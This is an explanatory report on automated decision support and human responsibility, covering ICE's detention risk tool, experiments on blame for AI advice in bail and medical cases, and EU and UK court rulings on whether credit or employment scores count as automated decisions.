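A change in the paperwork for releases explains the sudden fall in releases in June 2017 better than officers' preferences do, because officers are unlikely to have become twice as strict overnight. Officers had always had to give a reason for disagreeing with the tool. Before the edit, they could release many people without disagreeing with it, because it had recommended release or left the question open. Afterwards, the tool still referred some cases to a supervisor, but it recommended detention in the great majority, and officers who wanted to release someone in those cases had to contradict it in writing. ICE had not rewritten the override rule, but the edit extended it to many people whom officers could previously have released without giving a reason.

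The supervisors' behaviour is the best evidence that pressure from above influenced decisions. After the edit, the tool recommended detention for many people who would previously have received a more lenient result. Supervisors should then have found it easier to approve officers' decisions to release people, but they overruled more of them. Pressure from above would explain this, but so would the higher flight-risk scores.

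Kentucky's independent judges also responded to a changed recommendation, with lenient bail rising by about 15 percentage points, so such an effect doesn't require a hierarchy. A hierarchy may strengthen the effect, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show by how much.

Later figures show the same reluctance to override detention advice. HSToday reports on a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, which found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found that staff had not sufficiently justified 71% of them. Officers who read this finding learn that auditors may criticize them for releasing someone against the tool's advice, so following the advice is safer for them.

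### A policy without an announcement

ICE changed what appeared on officers' screens, which had much the same effect as a rule or staff memo calling for more detention but gave lawyers and judges no such text to challenge. The regulation still called for individual decisions, and officers still had the authority to release people. Hausman calls this "nontransparent administrative policy change" and suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

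Outsiders had little chance of noticing the change. Detainees never saw their results, and Evans and Koulish needed four years and a lawsuit to obtain the tool's methodology. The government at first said it had no relevant records. Supervisors may also have been partly unaware of what the tool measured, because ICE had replaced some flight-risk factors with enforcement priorities and still presented the result as "risk". According to HSToday, the office overseeing the tool closed in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

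The policy was also easier to deny because the tool only advised officers. If officers make every decision, an agency can attribute a 95% detention rate to thousands of separate judgements. ICE made a similar argument in court.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE over what they called a "No-Release Policy" at its New York office. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed the office's records as the plaintiffs' expert. Judge Hellerstein set out Hausman's figures in *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

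| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released or offered bond, all cases | 29% | Under 2% |
| Released or offered bond, low danger and low flight risk | 47% | 4% |

ICE replied that it had no such policy and considered every case individually. It attributed the high detention rate partly to the people it was arresting, most of whom had a conviction or a pending charge. That could explain some of the overall fall in releases, but it doesn't easily explain the fall among people whom ICE's tool rated low on both risks. If ICE had made the scoring stricter, as the plaintiffs alleged, people who still received low ratings should have been safer to release than before.

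Every ICE office used the same tool, but releases fell by more than 90% in New York and by about half nationally. Local instructions or attitudes probably account for much of the difference.

Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020. He wrote that an agency may change its policy but must acknowledge and explain the change. He also noted that courts have inferred a policy from an agency's conduct even when the agency denied having one. Under that approach, human involvement is no defence if the humans almost always reach the same result.

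The parties settled in 2022, though Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE still disputed the allegations. ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, document its reasoning and train its officers. In March 2025, the plaintiffs returned to court, alleging that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025). A judge later ordered ICE to comply and extended the monitoring by a day for each day it had failed to, the plaintiffs' lawyers report in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law and Enforce New Yorkers' Right to Release*.

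By then ICE was also narrowing the group of people whose release its officers could consider. In guidance issued in July 2025, ICE took the position that people who had entered the country without being admitted could not ask an immigration judge for bond and could leave detention only through a limited form of release called parole. A risk score therefore has little influence on whether they are released. Unlike the 2017 edit, this policy was set out in writing that a court could read. A letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cites a January 2026 Politico report that hundreds of judges had rejected the policy.

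ICE was using the RCA as late as September 2023, according to the inspector general's figures. It is unclear whether officers still used it in 2026, or whether "release" ever returned as a possible output.

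## Who is held responsible when a program advises and when it decides

ICE could say that its officers made every custody decision, because its software only advised them. Researchers have tested whether the public accepts this kind of argument by describing invented cases to people and asking who is responsible.

### Two bail experiments

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two online experiments that gave an AI program different roles. In the first, 200 US residents imagined a newspaper story about a Florida court where junior judges alternated between getting bail advice from the program and from another judge hired as an adviser. In the second, 194 others imagined that the court alternated between the program and human judges to decide bail.

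Both experiments used the same 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to rate a defendant's risk from 1 to 10. Those scores are assessments, but Lima and colleagues relabeled 1 to 5 as "grant bail" and 6 to 10 as "deny bail", so respondents in both experiments saw an output that named an action.

Each respondent saw eight defendants, four with the program and four with a human in the same role. They read the advice or decision and learned whether the defendant had committed a new crime within two years. They then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). For some respondents the statements were about preventing new offences, and for others they were about protecting the defendant's rights.

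The statements covered eight notions of responsibility from philosophy and psychology. Obligation is a duty to see that something gets done, though not necessarily to do it oneself. Task means that doing it is one's own job. Authority means being in charge, and power means having the necessary skills. Answerability is a duty to justify one's advice or decision. The other three concern an outcome that has already occurred. They are having caused it, deserving blame or praise for it (which Lima and colleagues count as one notion), and being liable for it, which here means owing compensation to those harmed.

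The table shows how much higher respondents rated a human than the program in the same role. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Notion | What the statement claimed | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Should ensure the goal is met | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Task | Has the job of meeting it | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Authority | Has the authority to meet it | 0.75* | 0.89* |
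| Power | Has the skills to meet it | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for the outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Praise | Deserves praise for the outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Whether the program advised or decided, respondents thought it had less authority and skill than a human, and less of a duty to do the job. Yet they held it about as responsible as a human for causing the outcome, and about as blameworthy and liable. Lima and colleagues suggest that people judge cause before they assign blame, so those who think a program and a human contributed equally to a bad outcome will blame them equally.

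Blame was similar but not heavy, since respondents assigned blame and liability less than the other notions of responsibility, to both humans and programs. Lima and colleagues suggest that liability ratings may have been low because many US states don't compensate people for wrongful imprisonment, so respondents may not have expected anyone to pay. The experiments also don't prove that blame was equal, because respondents saw the blame statement only for some combinations of advice and outcome, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

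### Where the role seemed to matter

Respondents praised human decision-makers more than programs that made decisions, but they praised human and program advisers about equally. Lima and colleagues explain this by arguing that a judge controls the outcome and so earns more credit than an adviser, while praising a program seems pointless because praise is partly a way to encourage good conduct. By the same argument, blaming a program would be pointless too, but they cite evidence that people have a strong urge to blame someone or something when harm occurs.

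Respondents wanted every adviser and decision-maker to justify what they did, and they rated this answerability highest of all. They expected slightly less justification from the program than from a human when it advised, but no less when it decided. A court that let a program decide bail could therefore expect the public to demand reasons, as it would from a judge.

However, Lima and colleagues compared the program with a human only within each role. They didn't test whether the gap between program and human differed between roles, or whether people judged the program differently when it decided than when it advised. They could have, because they randomly assigned respondents to the two experiments. The findings on praise and justification are therefore only suggestive evidence that the role made a difference.

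The first experiment also can't show whether advice protects a judge from blame, because the judge always followed it and respondents rated only the adviser. If people blamed the program for bad advice, they might have blamed the judge less, or they might have blamed both in full.

Respondents blamed humans and programs roughly one point more for granting bail than for denying it, which is consistent with Albright's assumption that caution protects a judge's reputation. But they assigned less blame when the defendant reoffended, the opposite of what a judge who fears bad publicity would expect. Both results are hard to interpret because the advice and the outcome determined which respondents saw the blame statement.

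### Blame for the human reviewer

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) showed each of 300 adults one of three versions of a legal decision that turned out badly because relevant mitigating information had received too little weight. None of the participants were recruited as legal experts. They rated the responsibility of both a fictional human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

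| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Checked for obvious procedural errors and confirmed the recommendation | 3.87 | 4.76 |

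The reviewer's responsibility score fell by 1.12 points when the AI went from organising information to recommending, and by another 0.57 when the reviewer did little more than confirm. Even then, the score was close to the middle of the scale. A human reviewer with little influence over a decision could therefore still get a good deal of the blame for it.

Liu and Li point out that they changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene together. In the first version, the reviewer had assessed the evidence himself, so it isn't surprising that people held him more responsible for a mistake in weighing it. The study would need a version in which the AI made a recommendation but the reviewer still assessed all the evidence independently to show the effect of the recommendation alone.

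The study's records are also incomplete. Liu and Li started with 318 candidates and can't establish why 18 dropped out of the sample, or whether those 18 had already read a version of the story. Eighteen people are too few to explain differences of this size, but their loss means the three groups may not be perfectly comparable.

### Whether following advice protects a physician

A recommendation protects a professional only if people blame her less for a choice when the recommendation supports it. Testing this requires cases in which professionals make the same choice with and without that support.

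Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed about 2,000 US adults as potential jurors. Each read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same choice, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

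When the system recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 4.55. But a physician who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so each comparison mixes a reaction to the disagreement with a reaction to the treatment. Grouping the scores by the dose the patient received separates the two reactions.

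| Dose the patient received | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Physicians' reasonableness ratings were 1.22 points higher when they gave the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A physician who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's recommendation therefore seemed more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against it.

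The ratings come from 1,356 people. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the story. This left 401 people in one group and only 284 in another, so some versions of the story were probably harder to follow. The findings held when Tobia and colleagues included everyone.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new groups of respondents in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries weigh the testimony of experts each side hires. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how much higher the rating was when the AI had recommended the dose the patient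 received, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Respondents | Standard dose | Nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 1.22 (0.98 to 1.46) | 1.22 (0.94 to 1.50) |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 0.42 (0.16 to 0.67) | 0.42 (0.15 to 0.71) |
| 1,358 German adults | 0.30 (0.06 to 0.53) | 0.07 (−0.18 to 0.33) |
| 248 German physicians | 0.24 (−0.22 to 0.71) | 0.76 (0.17 to 1.34) |

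Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American findings held up over time. The effect of the AI's support went in the same direction as in 2020 but was only about a third as large. The question's wording differed between the two surveys, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that Americans had come to care less about an AI's advice.

Among German adults, the AI's support clearly helped only a physician who gave the standard dose, while among German physicians it clearly helped only one who gave the nonstandard dose. About 60 physicians read each version, so the estimates for physicians are too imprecise to show that the AI's support mattered more for one dose than for the other. The physicians rated their fictional colleague more favourably overall than either group of laypeople did.

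These respondents judged a one-page story without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice suits also settle before they reach a jury, though Tobia and colleagues note that lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind. A physician deciding whether to follow an AI's advice also has to consider how likely it is to harm the patient, and if she is confident that the advice is wrong, some protection from blame is a poor reason to follow it.

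Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so the ratings can't show whether accepting the advice protects physicians or whether rejecting it exposes them to blame they would otherwise have escaped. A physician whose hospital already uses the system has the same incentive to follow it either way. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy one, because a system that mainly exposes physicians who reject its advice could increase the total liability of the hospital's physicians. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on medical AI, likewise predicts that liability will influence hospitals and developers as well as physicians.

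### Missing what the software found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists accused of malpractice for missing an abnormality on a scan. They considered a radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality than if no AI had been involved.

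Brown University (2025) reports that half of the participants sided with a patient whose brain bleed both the AI and the radiologist had missed. The proportion fell to a third when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it marks as clear that contain a bleed. This may be because a bleed seems harder to spot if software that rarely misses one has missed it too.

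The AI in this case produced an assessment of whether a bleed was present and made no recommendation about treatment. A radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it still faced more blame. Calling a tool's output an assessment may therefore do little to protect a professional who disagrees with it, especially when the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the software was right.

A later study by Penn State radiologist Michael Bruno and researchers from Brown University and Seton Hall's law school suggests that how radiologists use the software also affects blame. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. According to Penn State, jurors were also less likely to find a radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI.

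A second reading changes the procedure but not what the output is called. It gives jurors evidence that the radiologist exercised some judgement, though it also takes time, which hospitals hope to save by using AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol. He reports the first claims naming AI as a possible factor to reach NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's public health service. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a tool's advice, and to give a reason other than that the tool produced it. Such notes could help a physician defend overriding the tool, but they could also show that she dismissed a correct warning.

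### What physicians expect

None of these experiments measured how responsible professionals themselves felt. Liu and Li asked how much the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, and the rating fell from 5.66 when the AI organised documents to 4.70 when it recommended and 3.88 when the reviewer mainly confirmed. But these ratings came from outsiders judging a fictional person, and they had already read in the story how much influence the reviewer had.

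Interviews with physicians address responsibility a little more directly. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one physician imagined a psychiatrist who trusts a machine and then loses a patient to suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others weren't sure whether the physician, the hospital or the developer would be liable. Physicians also worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with a tool, for example when software flags a patient as a suicide risk but their own conversation with the patient suggests otherwise.

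Radiologists are similarly divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility if an AI system caused a bad outcome. Another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

These answers mostly concern the blame and liability that physicians expect, not how responsible they feel. Neither the interviews nor the survey varied the tool's role. A direct test would be to show professionals the same result as either a flag or a recommendation, let them choose, and then ask how much the choice felt like their own.

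### Whose values the decision expresses

Zeiser argues that finding someone to blame doesn't establish whose decision it was. He separates three kinds of responsibility: accountability (who deserves blame or punishment), answerability (who can explain and justify the decision) and attributability (whose values the decision expresses). Different people can bear different kinds, as when a manager takes the blame for a choice that an employee made and only the employee can explain.

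Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and specialist skills, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads every application herself, her choice of candidate expresses those values. But if she follows software that ranks the applicants, the choice may depend on a weighting of experience against education that she doesn't know about and wouldn't accept. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which arises when a tool relies on values that significantly influence the outcome and that its user hasn't endorsed.

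This can happen even when the software's prediction is accurate. Suppose the judge in the invented county thinks that releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again is as bad as four needless detentions. She should then detain anyone whose risk is above 20%, including Maria, whose risk is 24%. But the county has set its cut-off at a score of 8, which implies that one failure is no worse than about two needless detentions, and the screen shows "release". If the judge follows it, Maria goes free because of the county's values and not the judge's.

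Zeiser also thinks that if the judge agrees with the county without knowing what trade-off the cut-off represents, her agreement is a coincidence and the decision still doesn't express her judgement. He therefore suggests making a tool's values visible so that professionals can endorse or reject them, or letting professionals adjust the tool to their own values.

Some machine-learning tools make it difficult to see the values behind their output. Zeiser describes software that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other physicians would choose. An explanation might show which facts about the patient influenced the prediction, but not why those facts justify the treatment. The physicians whose past choices the software uses made value judgements about side effects and the aims of treatment, but the software turns those choices into a statistical pattern without recording the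 reasons for them.

### Values in a description

Replacing "release" with "moderate risk" would solve only part of the problem, because in Zeiser's view descriptions aren't neutral either.

In the invented county, a description could change the result. The county counts a missed court date and a new arrest as the same kind of failure. Suppose that, of 100 people with Maria's score, 16 would only miss a court date and eight would be arrested again. A judge who worries only about new arrests and accepts a risk of up to 20% would release Maria if she knew that the risk of a new arrest was 8%. If the screen shows only the combined risk of 24%, the judge would hold her. The county's treatment of the two failures as equally important would then determine the outcome, even though the output named no action.

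Zeiser also argues that people express their values in how they establish facts. A careful judge might want stronger evidence before believing someone is dangerous, or might check whether a score is less accurate for some groups. A judge who relies on a score leaves some of this work to its developers, whose standards may differ from hers.

Zeiser acknowledges that professionals already rely on other people's judgements about evidence. A physician who prescribes a drug based on a clinical trial hasn't chosen how the researchers measured its benefits. Zeiser replies that machine learning involves many judgements that developers make by intuition and don't always set out formally. This reply is weaker for a simple tool such as Kentucky's, because a judge could in principle check how much each answer counted.

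Attributability also comes in degrees, and Zeiser leaves open which decisions need it. Kentucky's legislature said openly that it wanted more lenient bail, so a judge who followed its recommendation could know what policy she was applying and decide whether she endorsed it. ICE removed "release" from its software's possible recommendations without announcing the change. An officer who didn't know about it could still take the blame for detaining someone, but he couldn't have endorsed the policy behind the recommendation or explained it to the detainee.

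Letting each professional adjust the tool would increase attributability the most, but it would make decisions less fair. If every judge in the invented county chose her own cut-off, each bail decision would reflect its judge's values, but whether Maria went home would depend on who was on duty that night.

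## Germany's SCHUFA credit score: a score that the EU's court called a decision

Survey respondents can divide responsibility between a person and a program, but EU data protection law gives people extra rights when a computer makes a decision about them, so courts must determine whether a computer made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to rule on whether a German credit score was such a decision, even though the score was an assessment and a lender made the final choice.

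### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy their customers are. It places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to calculate, for example, the probability that the person will repay a loan. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

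SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, and that they made the contract decisions. ICE defended its detention software in much the same way.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA objected that the answer no longer mattered, since it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score, but the CJEU still answered the question.

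### Article 22 and its three conditions

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats this right as a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as letting the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

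Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. There is a "decision".
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics).
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

On SCHUFA's account, the score didn't meet the first condition. The CJEU found that it met all three.

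The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court took this as a sign that the word is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments.

The score easily met the second condition because a computer had calculated it by profiling. Whether a bank employee had read OQ's application made no difference at this step, because the Court was examining how SCHUFA produced the score, not the refusal of the loan.

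The CJEU considered the lender's role under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that the score had at least a significant effect on the applicant. It therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

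The court used "decision" much more broadly than the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do. Under those guidelines, SCHUFA's score would be a prediction. Even if SCHUFA had called the score "background information", the ruling would still have depended on what lenders did with it.

### The gap between the agency and the lender

The Court also had a practical reason for reading Article 22 this way. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to automated decision-making can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no such right against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. She might have had it against the lender, but lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated. The Court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the scoring and the final decision between them.

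The ruling meant that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court could find only one possible basis for an exception, a provision of German law that lets companies use credit scores on certain conditions. It seriously doubted whether the provision was compatible with EU law, partly because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to settle this point. If the provision was invalid, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be in breach of the ban.

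### How much reliance is enough

The CJEU didn't say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. The English text of the judgment uses "draws strongly" in the ruling and "a determining role" in the reasoning. The German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively", in both places, and German was the language of the case. The difference could matter to a bank that weighs an applicant's score and income equally, because the bank draws strongly on the score, but the score alone doesn't determine the outcome.

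The only benchmark in the judgment is the finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" when a score is too low. Like a low override rate, this doesn't show how much influence the score had. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 96 after looking only at income and debts, the score changed six outcomes, but if they would have refused only 30, it changed 66. A comparison like the one in Dane County could distinguish these cases, but it isn't clear that the law requires one, since a bank might rely heavily on a score even where it would have reached the same result without it.

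A bank may also refuse applicants with low scores almost automatically, but only move those with high scores to the next stage. ICE's officers similarly overrode most advice to release people but hardly any advice to detain them. If a bank turns down an applicant with a good score because of her income, she would find it hard to argue that the score decided her case.

The judgment also leaves unclear which duties the agency and the lender each have to the applicant. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency itself makes automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on its scores. But the right to human intervention is awkward to apply to an agency. SCHUFA's staff could check the data behind a score, but only the bank could grant the loan, and its staff couldn't recalculate the score. If the bank's refusal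 is also automatic, both companies may have duties under Article 22.

The CJEU has since been clearer about explanations. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of CK, a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned her down because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court ruled that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In the earlier case, SCHUFA had itself decided to withhold this kind of detail from OQ.

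### When nobody can point to a refusal

National courts have had to work out what counts as proof. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. When customers want to pay by invoice or in instalments, the company may get a score from that agency or from one in its own corporate group, and a poor score can trigger an automatic refusal. A lower court held that the agency owed the man an explanation because its score was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with customers.

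The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about the man. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that a mere possibility was not enough. The lower court had not established that the company made any particular decision about him, let alone that the score had driven it.

This makes the right to an explanation less useful for finding out whether a score did any harm. A shopper who notices only that he can't pay by invoice may not know whether the reason was the agency's score, the group's own score or something else, and the agency may not know either.

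The test could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that produce the basis for someone else's decision. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter would fit that description. German courts were still working on the credit cases in July 2025, when a Munich appeal court issued an order on when producing a score counts as an automated decision (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz, 2025).

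### Whether a supplier should answer for its customers

SCHUFA had argued that any harm to applicants came from the independent decisions of the companies that used its scores, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*. The argument has some force. Suppose an agency sends the same score for the same person to two lenders. One rejects everyone below a cut-off, while the other reads the score alongside payslips and often lends anyway. By the CJEU's test, the agency has made an automated decision only in the first case, although it did the same thing both times. The agency may not know how each lender uses the score, and a lender could put it in breach of the law by changing policy without telling it. *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, from the law firm Noerr, describes the business models of credit agencies as "under great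 strain".

The Court's reply is that there would be a gap in protection if the score didn't count as a decision, since only the agency can explain the score. Agencies also sell scores to companies that are deciding whether to sign contracts, so they can ask those companies how they use the scores and write limits into the terms of sale. An agency has to justify only its own calculation and isn't liable for the refusal of the loan as such.

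These replies support a duty to explain better than they support a ban. Only the agency can explain its score, no matter how a lender uses it, so a duty to explain wouldn't have to depend on what the lender does. But the GDPR ties the right to an explanation to automated decision-making, so the Court had to either call the score a decision or leave OQ without an explanation. The Austrian mail-order case shows the drawback of calling it a decision, because the shopper's right against the agency now depends on what a shop did with his score.

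### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had tried to keep its scoring program purely advisory. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) describes the program, AMAS, which the AMS had been developing since 2016. AMAS estimates the probability that a job seeker will work a certain number of days within a certain period, and sorts people into groups with high, medium or low chances. It uses ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and the regional job market, but not motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

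Slides in *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), from the German e-government association NEGZ, list the arrangements around the program. Advisers were to treat the result as a "second opinion" that lacked important factors only personal contact could reveal. They had to discuss it with the job seeker, take any worries seriously and record any disagreement. The slides also list training against bias, an ombuds office and monitoring to detect routine acceptance of the results. These arrangements might have made the label "second opinion" accurate.

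In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS as of 1 January 2021, when advisers were due to start using it, unless the AMS had found a proper legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that the guidelines didn't bind the AMS and that some advisers might simply adopt the result. Something similar had happened in Poland's job centres, where advisers were allowed to change a job seeker's category but had little time or encouragement to do so.

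The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It reasoned that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that AMAS was just a source of information for the adviser. The authority had warned that advisers with short appointments would routinely accept the results. The court replied that this concerned how well the AMS controlled its staff and did not affect whether the program was lawful.

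Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It noted that the lender in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say, and that the separation between a calculation and the resulting decision may be purely formal. Even if training and guidelines showed that advisers would not rely on AMAS alone, its result could still be decisive. The lower court therefore had to establish which other factors advisers would consider, how much those would count and how advisers were supposed to use the result. If those findings meant that Article 22 applied, the AMS would need a law authorising the program, and the judges saw no suitable provision in the statute that governs the AMS.

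There was little evidence from practice to answer those questions. Mandatory use of AMAS had been due to start on the day the ban took effect, and PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the ban had effectively shut the program down. AMAS had not been in routine use, so no one could count how often advisers departed from it.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to PPC Land, the advisers had retained meaningful authority and could override the program. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) gives a similar account. Authority to override can't be the whole reason for treating AMAS differently from SCHUFA's score, since banks can also lend to someone with a low score. A better reason is that an adviser who has to talk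 to the job seeker will learn things that AMAS leaves out, such as how motivated she is, whereas a bank employee may have little other information to weigh against a score. It is unknown whether advisers would have acted on what they learned. The ruling was of no practical use to the AMS, which had been obliged to delete all the program's data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

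### Meaningful human involvement

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal does not define "decision", so it would leave the SCHUFA test in place.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's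 approval, make regulations listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

The British test depends on what the person did, whereas the CJEU considered how much the score determined the outcome. If a bank employee reads every application carefully but still refuses almost everyone with a low score, the CJEU would probably treat the score as a decision. Under the British test, her reading might be enough to make the refusal a human decision. The Act doesn't settle whether a score can be a decision in its own right, and British courts aren't bound by EU judgments from after 2020. If only the lender's decision counts, a credit agency could again tell an applicant in OQ's position that it made no decision.

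Britain also regulates solely automated decisions less strictly. They are now generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change would remove an existing right for everyone whose case didn't involve sensitive data. On that view, a bank that drops its human reviewers faces much weaker legal restrictions than it would have under the old law.

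Organisations that keep reviewers still need to know what those reviewers must do. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London's public sector, calls for review that is timely, competent and more than "a token gesture". On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its own guidance.

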